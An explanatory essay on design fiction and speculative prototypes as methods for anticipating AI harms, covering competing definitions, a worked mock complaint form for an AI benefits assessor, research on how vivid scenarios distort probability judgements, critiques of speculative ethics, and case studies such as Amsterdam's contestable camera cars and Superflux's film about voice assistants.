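# Design fiction and speculative prototypes as tools for anticipating AI harms

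## What design fiction is and why it is applied to AI

Design fiction is the practice of making objects, images or texts that belong to an imagined future, so that people can discuss that future in concrete terms. These speculative artefacts can be mock products, short films, user manuals, catalogues or newspaper pages dated some years ahead. Designers have applied the practice to drones, smart homes and medical devices. Researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI), hoping that people who see or handle such an artefact will notice harms they would miss in an abstract discussion.

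Design fiction is closely related to several other practices with overlapping names, and the people who named them disagree about what they are for. Some of the disagreements are about labels, but one bears directly on whether the method is useful for finding harms.

### The definitions and where they conflict

The most quoted definition of design fiction comes from the science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling, who called it "the deliberate use of diegetic prototypes to suspend disbelief about change" in Slate's *Bruce Sterling on Design Fictions* (2012). Film scholars call the world inside a story its diegesis, and a diegetic prototype is a technology that works inside that world and so looks possible to the audience. Sterling's example was the flat tablet in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which looks so much like an iPad that it came up in the lawsuits between Samsung and Apple. He insisted that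 design fiction is a kind of design, not a kind of fiction, and that it "tells worlds rather than stories".

Three years earlier, Julian Bleecker of the studio Near Future Laboratory had described design fiction in almost the opposite way. The blog post that introduced his founding essay, Near Future Laboratory's *Design Fiction* (2009), calls the practice "making things that tell stories". Histories of the field usually credit Sterling with coining the phrase in 2005 and Bleecker with turning it into a practice. Sterling credits Bleecker with both, in remarks that Near Future Laboratory (2025) posted. The question of credit matters little, as does the distinction between worlds and stories, since most readers will supply a plot even for a user manual that has none.

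David Kirby coined the term "diegetic prototype" in *The Future Is Now* (2010), a study of scientists who advise film-makers, to describe something close to advertising. His opening case is the 1981 film *Threshold*, in which a surgeon implants a permanent artificial heart. Robert Jarvik, who had invented a real artificial heart, designed the film's version and modelled it on his own. Surgeons implanted Jarvik's real device in a living patient in December 1982, a little over a year after the film came out. By then, audiences had watched a donor heart fail, heard doctors promise the patient that she would be the same person afterwards, and heard the new heart start with a reassuring whirr. Kirby found that people who build diegetic prototypes include scenes that show a need for the technology and avoid scenes that would make it look risky. He calls the results "pre-product placements".

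Even a fictional technology's faults can help promote it. In *Too Much Truth*, Kirby told the curator Emmet Byrne that John Underkoffler, who designed the gesture-controlled computer in *Minority Report*, persuaded Steven Spielberg to let it go wrong once. Tom Cruise's character reaches out to shake a hand, and everything on the screen flies into a corner. Critics had doubted that such interfaces could follow hand movements closely enough, so Underkoffler showed the audience one that was too sensitive, and he later raised the money to build it.

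Kirby said in the same interview that he had meant the prototype to create desire, which makes it an odd tool to borrow for spotting harm. He accepts the borrowing, and said that Bleecker went a step further by asking how people might use a technology in ways its makers had not imagined. But designers can use the technique without asking that question, and one who likes a product can make a convincing artefact that leaves out the harms.

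Anthony Dunne and Fiona Raby, who taught at the Royal College of Art in London, complain in *Speculative Everything* (2013) that design fictions "are rarely critical of technological progress" and come close to celebrating it. They trace this fault to the genre's origins in the technology industry. Their own term is speculative design, the wider practice of designing hypothetical products to raise questions rather than to build or sell them. They want such work to open a debate about which futures people would like and which they would not. Their earlier term, critical design, names the attitude behind this practice. In *Critical Design FAQ*, they call critical design "a position rather than a method" and contrast it with affirmative design, which reinforces the status quo.

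Bleecker's studio, Near Future Laboratory, makes roughly the same distinction without the criticism. According to its post *What is Speculative Design* (2024), design fiction explores futures from within existing systems, while speculative design aims to disrupt them, and the argument over which to prefer is "largely academic". The post's header image shows mock products for an age of AI, including a "Hallucination Hobbler", presumably for models that confidently state falsehoods.

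Two other traditions differ mainly in their materials. The futurist Stuart Candy works on experiential futures, which are staged settings that let people see, touch or smell an imagined future. In Honolulu's Chinatown, he and Jake Dunagan interviewed residents and shopkeepers, then put up signs announcing the arrival of Starbucks and luxury apartments to make a fear of gentrification visible in the street. At Intel, a chip could take seven to ten years to go from design to production, so the company had to guess what people would want by then. Brian David Johnson, a futurist there, used science fiction prototyping to address this problem. The web guide *Science Fiction Prototyping* quotes his definition of a prototype as "a short story, movie or comic based specifically on a science fact". The writer picks a piece of science, builds a world around it, finds the point where the science changes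 that world, follows the effects on people and their response, and finally asks what the exercise has taught.

Writers on design fiction also disagree about how far it may deceive its audience. Sterling rules out hoaxes as fraud. Dunne and Raby call it cheating to fool viewers into thinking that a prop is real, and advise designers to exaggerate its unreality slightly. Yet in their FAQ they want viewers of critical design to be unsure whether an object is serious or real, and it is hard to follow both pieces of advice. Candy's street signs, which nobody in the neighbourhood had ordered, come closer to deception. A false object can frighten people about something that is not happening, which is a real drawback in a method meant to inform them about risk.

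### A complaint form for an AI benefits assessor

In 2015, the design researchers Joseph Lindley and Paul Coulton proposed a definition that avoids most of these disputes. In their definition, a design fiction creates a story world and prototypes something within it to open a space for discussion. The prototype can be of anything.

For example, suppose a designer invents a story world in which an AI system decides who receives disability and housing benefits. The designer makes only one artefact, the form that claimants use to complain about a decision, and uses it to prototype both the AI system and the office around it. The space for discussion is a table where claimants, caseworkers and officials read the form together.

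Anyone who drafts such a form has to settle questions that a general conversation about "AI in welfare" can leave open.

| Line on the form | What its maker has to settle |
|---|---|
| Name of claimant, and of anyone completing this form for them | Whether the people affected can complain alone. Someone with dementia, or with little of the language, may need a relative, an adviser or a software agent, and the office must then trust that helper with private records. |
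| Date you received our decision | Whether the office sends a decision at all. Some claimants may learn of it only when the money fails to arrive. |
| Reason the assessor gave | Whether the assessor gives reasons, and whether they match the way it reached the result. |
| What was wrong? Tick one: income, household, health, identity | Which errors the office admits are possible. |
| Attach your evidence | Who has to prove the error. The claimant may hold only the records that the assessor misread in the first place. |
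| Payments stop until we finish our review | Who bears the cost of a mistake while it lasts. |
| An officer will review your case within 28 days | Whether the officer is a person, sees the assessor's conclusion before forming a view, and has the time and authority to overrule it. |
| We may use your complaint to improve the assessor | Whether one successful complaint corrects the error for everyone it touched, or only for the person who wrote in. |

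A group can quickly agree that automated benefit decisions might be unfair. It is harder to agree on the text of a mock decision letter, because the designer has to specify whether payments stop or continue. If the designer writes that they stop, the letter describes a family without rent money for 28 days because of a misread payslip.

The tick-boxes are the most instructive part because they give no option to a claimant who suspects that the assessor treats a whole group of people worse. One claimant could not show this pattern, since it would appear only to somebody who compared hundreds of forms. The designer may realise at this point that nobody in the imagined office has that job. This harm comes from the office as much as from the software, so a test of the assessor's accuracy could miss it.

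The designer chose the 28 days and the stopped payments, so they are not evidence about any real benefits office. Somebody with Underkoffler's motives could draft the same form with payments that continue, a named officer and a reply by Friday, and the assessor would look safe. Lindley and Coulton's definition would cover that version too. It would even cover a form that nobody ever saw, since the third part of the definition concerns what the maker intends, not whether a useful discussion follows.

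### Forecasting, scenario planning, red teaming and science fiction

The benefits assessor example also helps distinguish design fiction from related methods. A forecaster would estimate the chance that, say, the office will wrongly stop more than one payment in a hundred next year. Once the year is over, anyone can score the forecast. Dunne and Raby reject this approach. They write that predictions about technology have failed repeatedly and that making more of them is "a pointless activity".

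They borrow a diagram from Candy in which cones widen from the present into the future, one each for probable, plausible and possible futures, with another for preferable ones. They think most design stays within the probable. Scenario planning explores plausible futures. Companies such as Royal Dutch Shell developed it in the 1970s so that they could survive any of several economic and political futures without having to guess which would happen. A scenario is a written sequence of future events with particular people and causes, as in *AI 2027*, a narrative of AI development published in 2025. For the benefits office, planners might write one future in which a recession doubles the number of claims and another in which a court forbids automated refusals, then check the office's plans against both. Design fiction usually works at a smaller scale, showing one object that one person uses on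 an ordinary day. The object may well come from a scenario somebody else wrote.

Red teaming needs a system to attack. Testers feed the assessor forged payslips or contradictory medical letters and record any failures, and another team can repeat the attack to see whether they recur. Design fiction can start before there is anything to test, and it also covers the letters, deadlines and staff around the software. But a red team with access to the software will produce better evidence of how it fails than an invented form will.

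Ordinary science fiction has to work as a story first. Sterling observes that film props show little serious design thinking, because nobody has asked what they would cost to make or how anyone would maintain them. Design fictions tend to keep the prop but leave out the hero. Dunne and Raby also require that a scenario be scientifically possible and that a believable path, even a wholly fictional one, lead to it from the present. Design fiction and science fiction still overlap, since Kirby's prototypes appear in Hollywood films and many of Johnson's are short stories.

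Dunne and Raby reject prediction, but they also hold that exploring alternatives lets people spot early the "factors that may lead to undesirable futures" and deal with them. Saying that a factor may lead to a bad outcome is already a loose prediction, because it is a claim about causes that can be wrong. Anyone who uses design fiction to anticipate harm faces the same difficulty. For example, if a designer tells a benefits office that its appeals process will leave people without rent money, events can show whether the designer was right. Designers can reasonably reply that they only want to help people discuss what they value, so nobody needs to check their artefacts against events, but then they can't also claim to foresee anything.

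### The Collingridge dilemma

The case for using design fiction early in a technology's development rests on a problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but know too little about its effects to say what needs changing. By the time the effects are clear, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

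The benefits office would face the dilemma too. Before it signs a contract, it can require continued payments during an appeal by adding a sentence, but it has no error records to suggest that the sentence is needed. Five years later it has plenty of records, but the caseworkers who used to make the decisions have left, other departments' databases rely on the assessor's output, and the supplier charges for every alteration. Design fiction is an attempt to gain some of this later knowledge before the contract is signed.

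Collingridge doubted that such attempts would work. He thought people would keep failing to foresee the social effects of technologies, and he advised them to keep their choices easy to reverse. The two approaches can help each other, since an office may learn from a complaint form which clause it would regret being unable to change. Still, Collingridge's doubt is a good reason to ask for evidence that the foresight works.

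AI makes the dilemma harder because a company can train one general-purpose model and sell it to a benefits office, a school and a hospital. Its engineers can test the model, but they will not see most of the places where it is used, and many of the harms depend on conditions there, such as who reads the output, how long an appeal takes, and whether anyone can overrule the result. A speculative artefact is a cheap way to examine one such place before anybody has spent money on deploying the model there. The argument is weaker for systems already in use, because an office that has run an AI assessor for two years has real complaints to study before it imagines new ones.

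### Three claims to test

Advocates of design fiction for AI tend to run three claims together, and evidence for one of them does little for the others.

The most modest claim for design fiction is that it helps people name more harms. Researchers can test this by comparing people who have worked with an artefact or a story with people who have not. They sort the answers into a fixed list of harm categories, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and physical injury. They then measure coverage, which is how many categories a person or group names and how evenly the answers are spread across them.

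High coverage does not establish that the harms people name are real or likely. Workshop participants can list many harms that never occur and miss the one that does. The only way to find out is to compare their list with records of what happened, or with other evidence that does not come from their imaginations.

The most ambitious claim for design fiction is that it changes decisions. A decision effect is a change in a product, rule or budget that would not have happened without the speculative work. If officials read the complaint form and then wrote continued payments into the supplier's contract, that might be a decision effect, but someone would have to show that the officials had not already been planning to do it.

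## How imagining a harm can inform or mislead judgement

Someone who reads the complaint form from the imagined benefits office may notice a harm they had never considered: payments stop while the office reviews its own mistake. They may also come to think this is likely, although nothing in the form shows how often it happens. Designers and philosophers have written mostly about how fiction gives people new ideas, and psychologists mostly about how imagining something distorts people's estimates of how likely it is; both groups make a good case.

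### Fiction as a thought experiment

Galileo attacked the view that heavy objects fall faster than light ones by imagining a heavy stone tied to a light stone. If the view were right, the light stone would slow the heavy one down, so the pair would fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair also weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should fall faster. The view therefore contradicts itself, which we can see without doing an experiment.

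Blythe and Encinas (2018), in *Research Fiction and Thought Experiments in Design*, argue that design fiction is a thought experiment of this general kind. They accept that fiction sometimes predicts correctly, but they value it mainly for producing ambiguous artefacts that help people think carefully about a new technology. Their article includes a fake Wikipedia entry on Valdis Ozols, a Latvian historian who supposedly wrote science fiction under Soviet rule. In his story *Infinite Music*, which the entry dates to 1940, a machine combines tones and tempos to compose and copyright billions of tunes at once. An American corporation then declares every possible future melody its property for seventy-five years.

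*Infinite Music* works as an argument. A rule that gives a tune to whoever composes it first seems fair while composing is slow, but it lets one company own all future music once a machine makes composing fast. Readers can see that the rule rested on an unstated assumption about speed without believing that anyone will build the machine. Dunne and Raby also like this form of argument. *Thought Experiments in Design Fiction for Visualization* (Panda, 2024) quotes Blythe and Encinas, who give the pair's two favourites as the *reductio ad absurdum*, which takes a claim to extremes to test it, and the counterfactual, which changes a historical fact to see what would have followed.

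The complaint form can expose an assumption in the same way. Suppose the benefits office promises that anyone may challenge a wrong decision, but also stops all payments during a review. If the assessor wrongly cut a claimant's money by a tenth, complaining would stop the other nine tenths until the review ended. Officials could work this out from the two rules alone, but they are more likely to notice it when they have to print both on one page.

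An office needs tests or records, not just the form, to find out how often the assessor misreads payslips, because the error rate depends on the software and on the payslips people send in. Galileo, by contrast, needed no measurements because the fault was in the logic of the view he was attacking.

Fiction may still help people find facts of this sort, because some of them have tacit knowledge, which people pick up from experience and rarely put into words. A caseworker who sees the line "Attach your evidence" might remark that many of her claimants throw their payslips away. The designer did not know this, and a general question about fairness might not have drawn it out.

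Readers can also miss a faulty inference in a story that reads smoothly. Panda used the language model GPT-4o to write short stories for ten thought experiments about charts and data. In one story, city planners map the existing parks and find a surplus in rich neighbourhoods and a deficit in poor ones. "Based on these findings", they propose to build the new park in a rich district. The story later presents incomplete data as the problem, but the planners' own maps already showed that the poor neighbourhoods had too few parks.

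### Explaining a failure that has not happened

Much of the evidence that imagined failure helps people find real problems comes from project management. In a premortem, a technique that the psychologist Gary Klein made popular, the leader tells a team that its project has failed spectacularly. Each member writes down alone every reason they can think of for the failure. Members then take turns reading out one reason, starting with the project manager, until the team has recorded them all.

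In *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein supports the technique with 1989 research by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. He writes that imagining that an outcome has already happened improves people's ability to "correctly identify" the reasons for it by 30 per cent. According to *The premortem*, a chapter on Jason Collins's website, participants gave about 30 per cent more reasons when they imagined that the event had certainly happened than when they considered that it might have. Mitchell and her colleagues did not assess the quality of the reasons, so their results do not support the word "correctly", and the extra reasons may have been bad ones.

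A later experiment described in the same chapter did measure quality. In 2016 Gallop and Bischoff gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had gone off only on contact. They trained some teams in brainstorming and others in the premortem, then gave each team 45 minutes to find risks. A panel of senior faculty members scored every risk for creativity and plausibility. The premortem teams found significantly more risks that scored well on both.

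The panel's scores are still opinions, but Gallop and Bischoff had taken their plan from the historical case of a torpedo and knew which unexpected problems had arisen. The premortem teams also named more of these problems. This is better evidence than a count of reasons, though it comes from a single case and compares the premortem only with brainstorming.

One of Klein's examples suggests why the technique might work. During a premortem for a military project, a participant who had been silent said that the team's algorithms would not run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. The developers had a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. Imagining the failure made it acceptable for people to say what they already knew, and the team could check the problem by running the software on a laptop.

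Other effects are not clearly improvements. In 2010, Veinott and colleagues asked 178 students to assess a plan for an H1N1 flu lockdown, and found that imagining its failure cut their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. Lower confidence is better only if people were overconfident to begin with. *Problems with Premortems* (2021), a research poster, reports that people who do premortems tend to blame bad luck, the weather and other things outside their control. If that carries over to AI companies, staff who imagine how their own product fails may think of malicious users more readily than of their own poor testing.

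### Why a detailed story is less likely than it seems

A speculative artefact persuades through detail, and each detail is one more thing that has to be true. The conjunction rule in probability theory states that

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

A and B can't both happen without A happening, so the pair can't be more probable than A alone. The same applies to a story with many steps, since every step has to happen for the whole story to happen. In the table below, each step in a story about the benefits office has a probability of 0.8 once the earlier steps have happened.

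| Step in the story | Probability of everything so far |
|---|---|
| The office buys an AI assessor | 0.80 |
| It lets the assessor stop payments without a caseworker's approval | 0.64 |
| The assessor misreads a claimant's payslip | 0.51 |
| Her payments stop | 0.41 |
| She complains, and the review takes the full 28 days | 0.33 |
| She can't borrow the rent | 0.26 |
| Her landlord starts to evict her | 0.21 |
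| She loses the flat before the money arrives | 0.17 |

A story can be unlikely even when each of its steps seems likely. If it has eight steps, and each has a 0.8 chance of happening given all the earlier ones, the chance of the whole story is 0.8 to the power of eight, or about 0.17. The probabilities must be conditional on the earlier steps because these steps depend on one another. If the steps were independent, their separate probabilities could be multiplied instead.

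This does not make eviction unlikely. The claimant could also lose her flat because the assessor confused her with someone else, because a letter went to an old address, or because the complaints page crashed. If there were ten independent routes to the same harm, each with a 5 per cent chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be about 40 per cent. It is therefore also a mistake to dismiss a harm because one story about it seems far-fetched.

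People often judge probability by how well a description fits, and added detail can improve the fit. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a fictional woman called Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second option was chosen by 85 per cent, but it cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Statistical training helped, but 36 per cent of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still made this error when they rated the two statements on a scale.

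Tversky and Kahneman ran similar experiments on forecasts, which are closer to design fiction. In April 1982 they asked half of 245 students to estimate the probability that a massive flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in 1983. The other half estimated the probability that an earthquake in California would cause a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people that year. The geometric mean of the estimates was 2.2 per cent for a flood anywhere in North America and 3.1 per cent for a flood caused by a California earthquake.

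Professional forecasters made the same error. That July, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants, many of whom had used scenarios in their work. One group put the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983 at 0.14 per cent. Another group put the chance of the same break together with a Russian invasion of Poland at 0.47 per cent.

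Scenarios seem to distort judgements of probability largely by suggesting causes. When Tversky and Kahneman asked whether a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had one and be over 55, 58 per cent of students chose the second answer. When the man over 55 was a different person from the one with the heart attack, the figure fell to 29 per cent. They also found that naming a motive made a crime seem more probable, especially if the motive was reasonable and fairly likely but would not have come to mind unprompted. Designers of good speculative artefacts look for causes of this kind. An artefact that shows people an unexpected route to harm is therefore useful for finding harms but also particularly likely to mislead people about how probable they are.

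Some psychologists object that people in these experiments may not have taken the word "probable" in its mathematical sense, or may have read "Linda is a bank teller" as "a bank teller and not a feminist". These objections are harder to apply to the Istanbul result. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each group of forecasters saw only one statement, so nobody could have read the plain version as a break in relations without an invasion. Still, people make the error much less often when asked about numbers of cases instead of probabilities, an effect Tversky and Kahneman were the first to describe. A workshop leader who wants an estimate would do better to ask how many benefits offices in a hundred will wrongly stop someone's payments than to ask how likely the story is.

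Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome was feasible and help to set bounds on probabilities, but they objected to using them as the main way to judge probability. Part of their reason was that scenarios bias judgement towards outcomes that need a chain of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, and against outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as a plan failing. Many AI harms are failures with many possible causes, so one vivid story may lead people to overestimate the probability of the events it describes and underestimate the total probability of harm.

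### What imagining does to expectations

People may come to expect an event because they have pictured it. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. The students knew they had only been imagining and had learned nothing new about the candidates. Carter won, so the exercise happened to move one group's expectations towards the actual result and the other's away from it.

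In Carroll's second experiment, 93 students imagined a college football team having a good season or a bad one. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major bowl game, but they did not predict a better season record. In both experiments, also asking students to explain the imagined event made no further difference. Carroll concluded that an event seems more probable once it is easier to imagine. Psychologists call this the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

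How easily people recall examples may affect their judgement more than how many they recall. *The Availability Heuristic*, by Kitzmann and Mistele, describes an experiment by Norbert Schwarz and colleagues in which people recalled either six or twelve occasions when they had been assertive. Those who recalled six rated themselves as more assertive, apparently because finding twelve was hard. If the same happens with risks, a facilitator who makes participants struggle to name twelve AI harms could leave them less worried than one who stops at six. Researchers who measure only the length of the list would miss whether participants became more or less worried.

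Experts make a related error when they split a possibility into parts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years comparing experts' political forecasts with events for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to Collins's chapter *Expert Political judgment*, Tetlock's basic method was to ask each expert to divide ten points among three possible outcomes by how likely each seemed. The outcomes might be that a government would lose ground, hold its position or gain ground.

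Tetlock also ran exercises in which experts broke broad outcomes down into the particular scenarios that could produce them. The probabilities they assigned rose as they did so, and could add up to more than 100 per cent. The most open-minded experts were especially prone to this, though they were the better forecasters elsewhere in Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*. LeCompte's review of the book reports that these self-critical "foxes" consistently beat the more doctrinaire "hedgehogs". But someone willing to take every scenario seriously can end up giving too much probability to all of them.

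For example, a manager at the benefits office might put the chance of a serious scandal next year at 10 per cent. Asked separately about misread payslips, leaked medical records, biased refusals and lost appeals, she might say 5 per cent for each. If at most one of these scandals could happen in a year, her later answers add up to a 20 per cent chance of a scandal, which contradicts her first answer. The contradiction does not show which estimate was wrong. The four stories may have swayed her, or she may have forgotten about medical records the first time.

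Forecasters can learn to spot such contradictions. In a later forecasting project, organisers trained participants in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development, for less than an hour a year. *Better forecasting*, also on Collins's site, describes the training as a rare successful attempt to teach people to overcome their biases. The scenario course taught participants to question assumptions and consider best and worst cases, but also to make the probabilities of all the options add up to 100 per cent. Few design fiction exercises require participants to give numbers, so most participants have no such check on their impressions.

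### Generalising from fictional evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, applied some of this psychology to science fiction in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). When he brought up advanced AI, people replied more than half the time by naming a film or Isaac Asimov's robots. He observed that they did not believe the films but treated them like historical cases from some other planet.

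Yudkowsky argues in part that the need to entertain distorts stories. He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who remarked that films do not show humanity going extinct without warning, since this would be dull to watch even if it were more probable than a heroic victory over robots. Yudkowsky adds that correcting for such distortions would not be enough, because a story has to follow one line of events and can't express uncertainty. In his parody of a story that tries to, the hero boarding an alien spacecraft holds a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, a crowbar with 20 per cent and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45 per cent.

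Yudkowsky also argues that starting from a film skips most of the reasoning. One bit of evidence doubles the odds on a claim. He treats the future shown in *The Matrix* as a 100-bit proposition, so specific that its starting odds are about one to 2<sup>100</sup>. After 98 bits of evidence the odds would be about one to four, and a handful more bits would make the claim nearly certain. Almost all the evidence is therefore needed to find a claim worth considering, and people who begin by asking whether *The Matrix* will come true have skipped that step.

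Even Yudkowsky found it hard to resist treating fiction as evidence. When someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as a sign that brain-computer interfaces would not add much intelligence, he replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware. Then he realised that he was defending the abilities of somebody who did not exist. The character's fate was not evidence of anything, though Vinge's decision to write it might be weak evidence of what Vinge expected.

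The argument is strongest against borrowed stories. Yudkowsky thinks the worst effect of other people's fiction is that it stops readers from using their own imaginations, though he supports this with quotations from other writers rather than an experiment. His criticism applies to a workshop that opens with a famous film about killer robots. It is weaker when caseworkers draft a complaint form starting from their own office's rules, because they have done some of the work of finding a possibility worth considering. They still have to settle on one version of events, since the form must give a single deadline even if nobody knows whether the office would choose 14 days or 60.

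### The critique of speculative ethics

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann raised a different objection in 2007, during a debate about nanotechnology. In *If and Then*, he criticised both supporters and opponents of human enhancement for imagining an incredible future and only then arguing about whether to welcome it. *Against nanoethics*, a post on the blog Soft Machines, describes this as a slide from "if" to "then", in which a writer first supposes that some technology is possible and then treats its consequences as problems that need attention now.

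Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that benefits offices will ever use software that reads claimants' thoughts, and a 90 per cent chance that they would abuse it if they had it. The chance that they will both have it and abuse it is therefore 1.8 per cent. Someone who has spent an afternoon discussing the abuse may put the chance closer to 90 per cent. Tversky and Kahneman explained their forecasters' errors in much the same way. They proposed that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are together, and that people overestimate the second probability because they are influenced by the first, which is higher.

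Nordmann also thought that speculation can use up ethical concern even when people reason correctly. He called this concern "a scarce resource" that people should not waste on incredible futures while current developments need attention. Writing later with a colleague, he complained that ethicists were discussing devices that could read thoughts and neglecting gradual changes that mattered more. He added that social scientists sometimes show the public dramatic visions of the future to get interesting responses. That remark matters for design fiction workshops because their organisers often hope to publish such responses.

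Rebecca Roache replied that whether a scenario is speculative matters less than how much is at stake. If an outcome would be bad enough, ordinary cost-benefit reasoning can favour preparing for it even when it is very unlikely. This answers the claim that ethicists should consider only probable futures. But a story about a terrible harm shows only how bad the harm would be, so the calculation still needs an estimate of its probability.

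In *Dirty hands, speculative minds, and smart machines*, Diane Michelfelder (2011) defends speculative thinking, looking mainly at computing and drawing on the history of environmental ethics. She argues that it can bring out neglected values, reveal new ways to frame an issue and, most importantly, let people ask questions that nobody would otherwise ask. These benefits do not depend on the imagined future coming true. Armin Grunwald takes the critics' complaint seriously, but proposes that much of the work they attack is better understood as exploratory philosophy than as ethics. A philosopher doing exploratory work can raise a question without claiming that anyone must act on it yet.

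Grunwald's proposal would answer much of Nordmann's complaint if writers kept to it. But organisations rarely pay for exploration alone, and a designer who has made a frightening artefact will often want someone to act on it. Nordmann's test also has a weakness, because someone has to decide which futures are incredible, and people have both dismissed credible futures and accepted incredible ones. In later work on anticipation, Nordmann wrote that people cope better with surprises when they take nothing for granted and have institutions that can adapt. A well-made fiction might help people take less for granted, even if nothing in it ever happens.

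### Adding a harm to the list

Much of this dispute goes away once people separate having a hypothesis from having evidence for it. An official who has never thought about payments stopping during a review can't look for that harm, budget for it or ask a supplier about it. After reading the complaint form, she can. She should give the harm some probability, taken from what she had set aside for problems she had not thought of, but the form is no reason to make that probability large.

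A story counts as evidence for a harm only if people would be more likely to tell it when the harm is common than when it is rare. A designer could invent the story of the stopped payments equally easily in either case, so it should not change a reader's estimate of how common the harm is. If a caseworker writes the same story because she has watched it happen four times this year, that estimate should rise. The evidence is her experience, which she could have reported in one sentence without fiction.

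Nordmann's point about scarce attention still applies despite this distinction, because checking each new hypothesis takes time and a good workshop can produce dozens. Carroll's result also suggests that people may give a harm more weight just because they have pictured it. The office can reduce that risk by removing the landlord, the flat and the 28 days from the story before anyone estimates how likely the harm is. That leaves the plain claim that wrong decisions will cut off some claimants' money while they appeal. If officials then assign probabilities to such claims, they can later use scoring rules to compare those probabilities with what happened. They can also start sooner by pulling fifty old appeal files and counting how many of those claimants went without money while they waited.

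## Studies of single artefacts shown to an audience

Researchers often study a speculative artefact by showing it to a few people and recording what they say. In four well-documented AI projects, the groups ranged from 8 to 23 people. Participants named many harms, but it is often hard to tell whether they thought of these themselves or the designers had already built them into the artefact.

### From a design brief to coded interviews

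Amsterdam uses camera cars to check whether drivers have paid for parking. Software reads the number plates, and an inspector looks at four photographs before the city issues a fine. The city has also tried out camera cars that detect rubbish in the street. *Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) turned that trial into a fiction about contestability, meaning people's ability to dispute what an AI system does and get a response.

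They hired a film-maker and chose a collage style because it could show complicated actions cheaply and looked accessible but slightly odd. They wrote the script from the academic literature on contestability, including their own earlier framework. They showed several risks instead of one so that viewers would not dismiss the video as unrealistic. Seven experts, all colleagues at their university, then graded a rough cut against criteria from the original design brief and suggested improvements.

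The finished video lasts just under two minutes. A camera car spots rubbish, software maps it, and the city sends out trucks. People then feel watched and avoid public places, the software mistakes other objects for rubbish, and a model trained on old data sends trucks to the wrong streets. Residents ask for an explanation, contact the city, talk to a representative and agree with the city on what to do. The city labels the car with its purpose, discards personal data, has a person check the images and retrains the model regularly. The video ends with a worker collecting rubbish as before.

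Between May and September 2022 the researchers interviewed 17 civil servants who worked with AI. They picked the first five themselves and asked them to suggest others. The interviews took place by video call and usually lasted 30 to 45 minutes. The researchers asked a few questions before showing the video and more after it. They marked the relevant passages in the transcripts, grouped them into themes and checked the results with respondents. They identified 13 challenges, which concerned residents' ability to take part, democratic control of the city's AI, and the city's capacity to respond.

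None of the 13 simply repeats one of the video's three risks. Many are problems with the remedy that the designers had proposed.

| What happens in the video | What civil servants said |
|---|---|
| Residents use an explanation to understand the system. | Even staff got the numbers wrong. They described a score of 0.8, which measures how well the software's outline of an object overlaps the real one, as 80 per cent accuracy. |
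| Residents contact the city about their concern. | Wealthier neighbourhoods already report more rubbish and get better service as a result. |
| Residents discuss the problem with a representative. | The city lacks the staff to do this every time. Those who handle freedom of information requests are two years behind. |
| The city changes the system. | If a contractor runs it, the city may have to wait for the next tender, and tenders typically last three years. |

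The remark about wealthier neighbourhoods is the most useful one here. The city sent out camera cars partly to find rubbish in places where people don't complain. If it adjusted the system whenever somebody complained, it might again favour the people who do. The designers had proposed complaints as the solution, and only the city employees saw how they could cause harm.

It is less clear that the video was necessary. These civil servants knew the city's systems well, and they might have said the same things if simply asked what would happen if residents could dispute the city's AI. The interviewers asked some questions before playing the video, but Alfrink and colleagues do not compare the answers from before and after. One respondent said the video made up for a lack of imagination and kept the conversation going. That was roughly what the researchers wanted, since they measured success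 by how thoughtfully viewers engaged with it.

They concluded that individual appeals are not enough, and that somebody must also review appeals in bulk and pass the results to developers and politicians. Nobody had this job in the invented benefits office. One civil servant argued that if ten people make the same complaint, something may be wrong.

### Whether the artefact dictates the answer

When designers show people a harm and then record that those people are worried about it, the findings mostly reflect the designers' own views. This objection can be raised against *Our Friends Electric*, a six-minute film that the London studio Superflux made in 2017 with a research studio at Mozilla. The film was partly advocacy, like *Slaughterbots*, a film against autonomous weapons from the same year.

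The film features three fictional voice assistants. Eddi learns about its owner by constantly asking "why". It eventually notices his trips to the bathroom at night and books him a doctor's appointment. Karma phones an energy company on its owner's behalf to demand a refund, and becomes more hostile as the household adjusts its dials for politeness and confidence. Sig's owner has programmed it to talk like a depressed anti-capitalist philosopher. Sig misunderstands one of her complaints and orders a tonne of horse manure.

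The film's makers had settled on much of its message beforehand. *Our Friends Electric* (Rogers, Clarke and colleagues, 2019) describes a four-day summit in Italy where experts agreed on themes for the project, including that voice assistants have no workable way to get consent from everyone in earshot and that every object embodies its designers' ideology. In the film's announcement, Mozilla's *New Film, Magazine* (2017), Michelle Thorne of Mozilla says her studio had already found that most voice assistants "only encourage you to consume". Sig's order of manure turns that finding into a joke. The European Patent Office (EPO) acquired the film, and its catalogue page, EPO's *Superflux*, describes it as not directly taking a stand, although the makers were more open about their aims.

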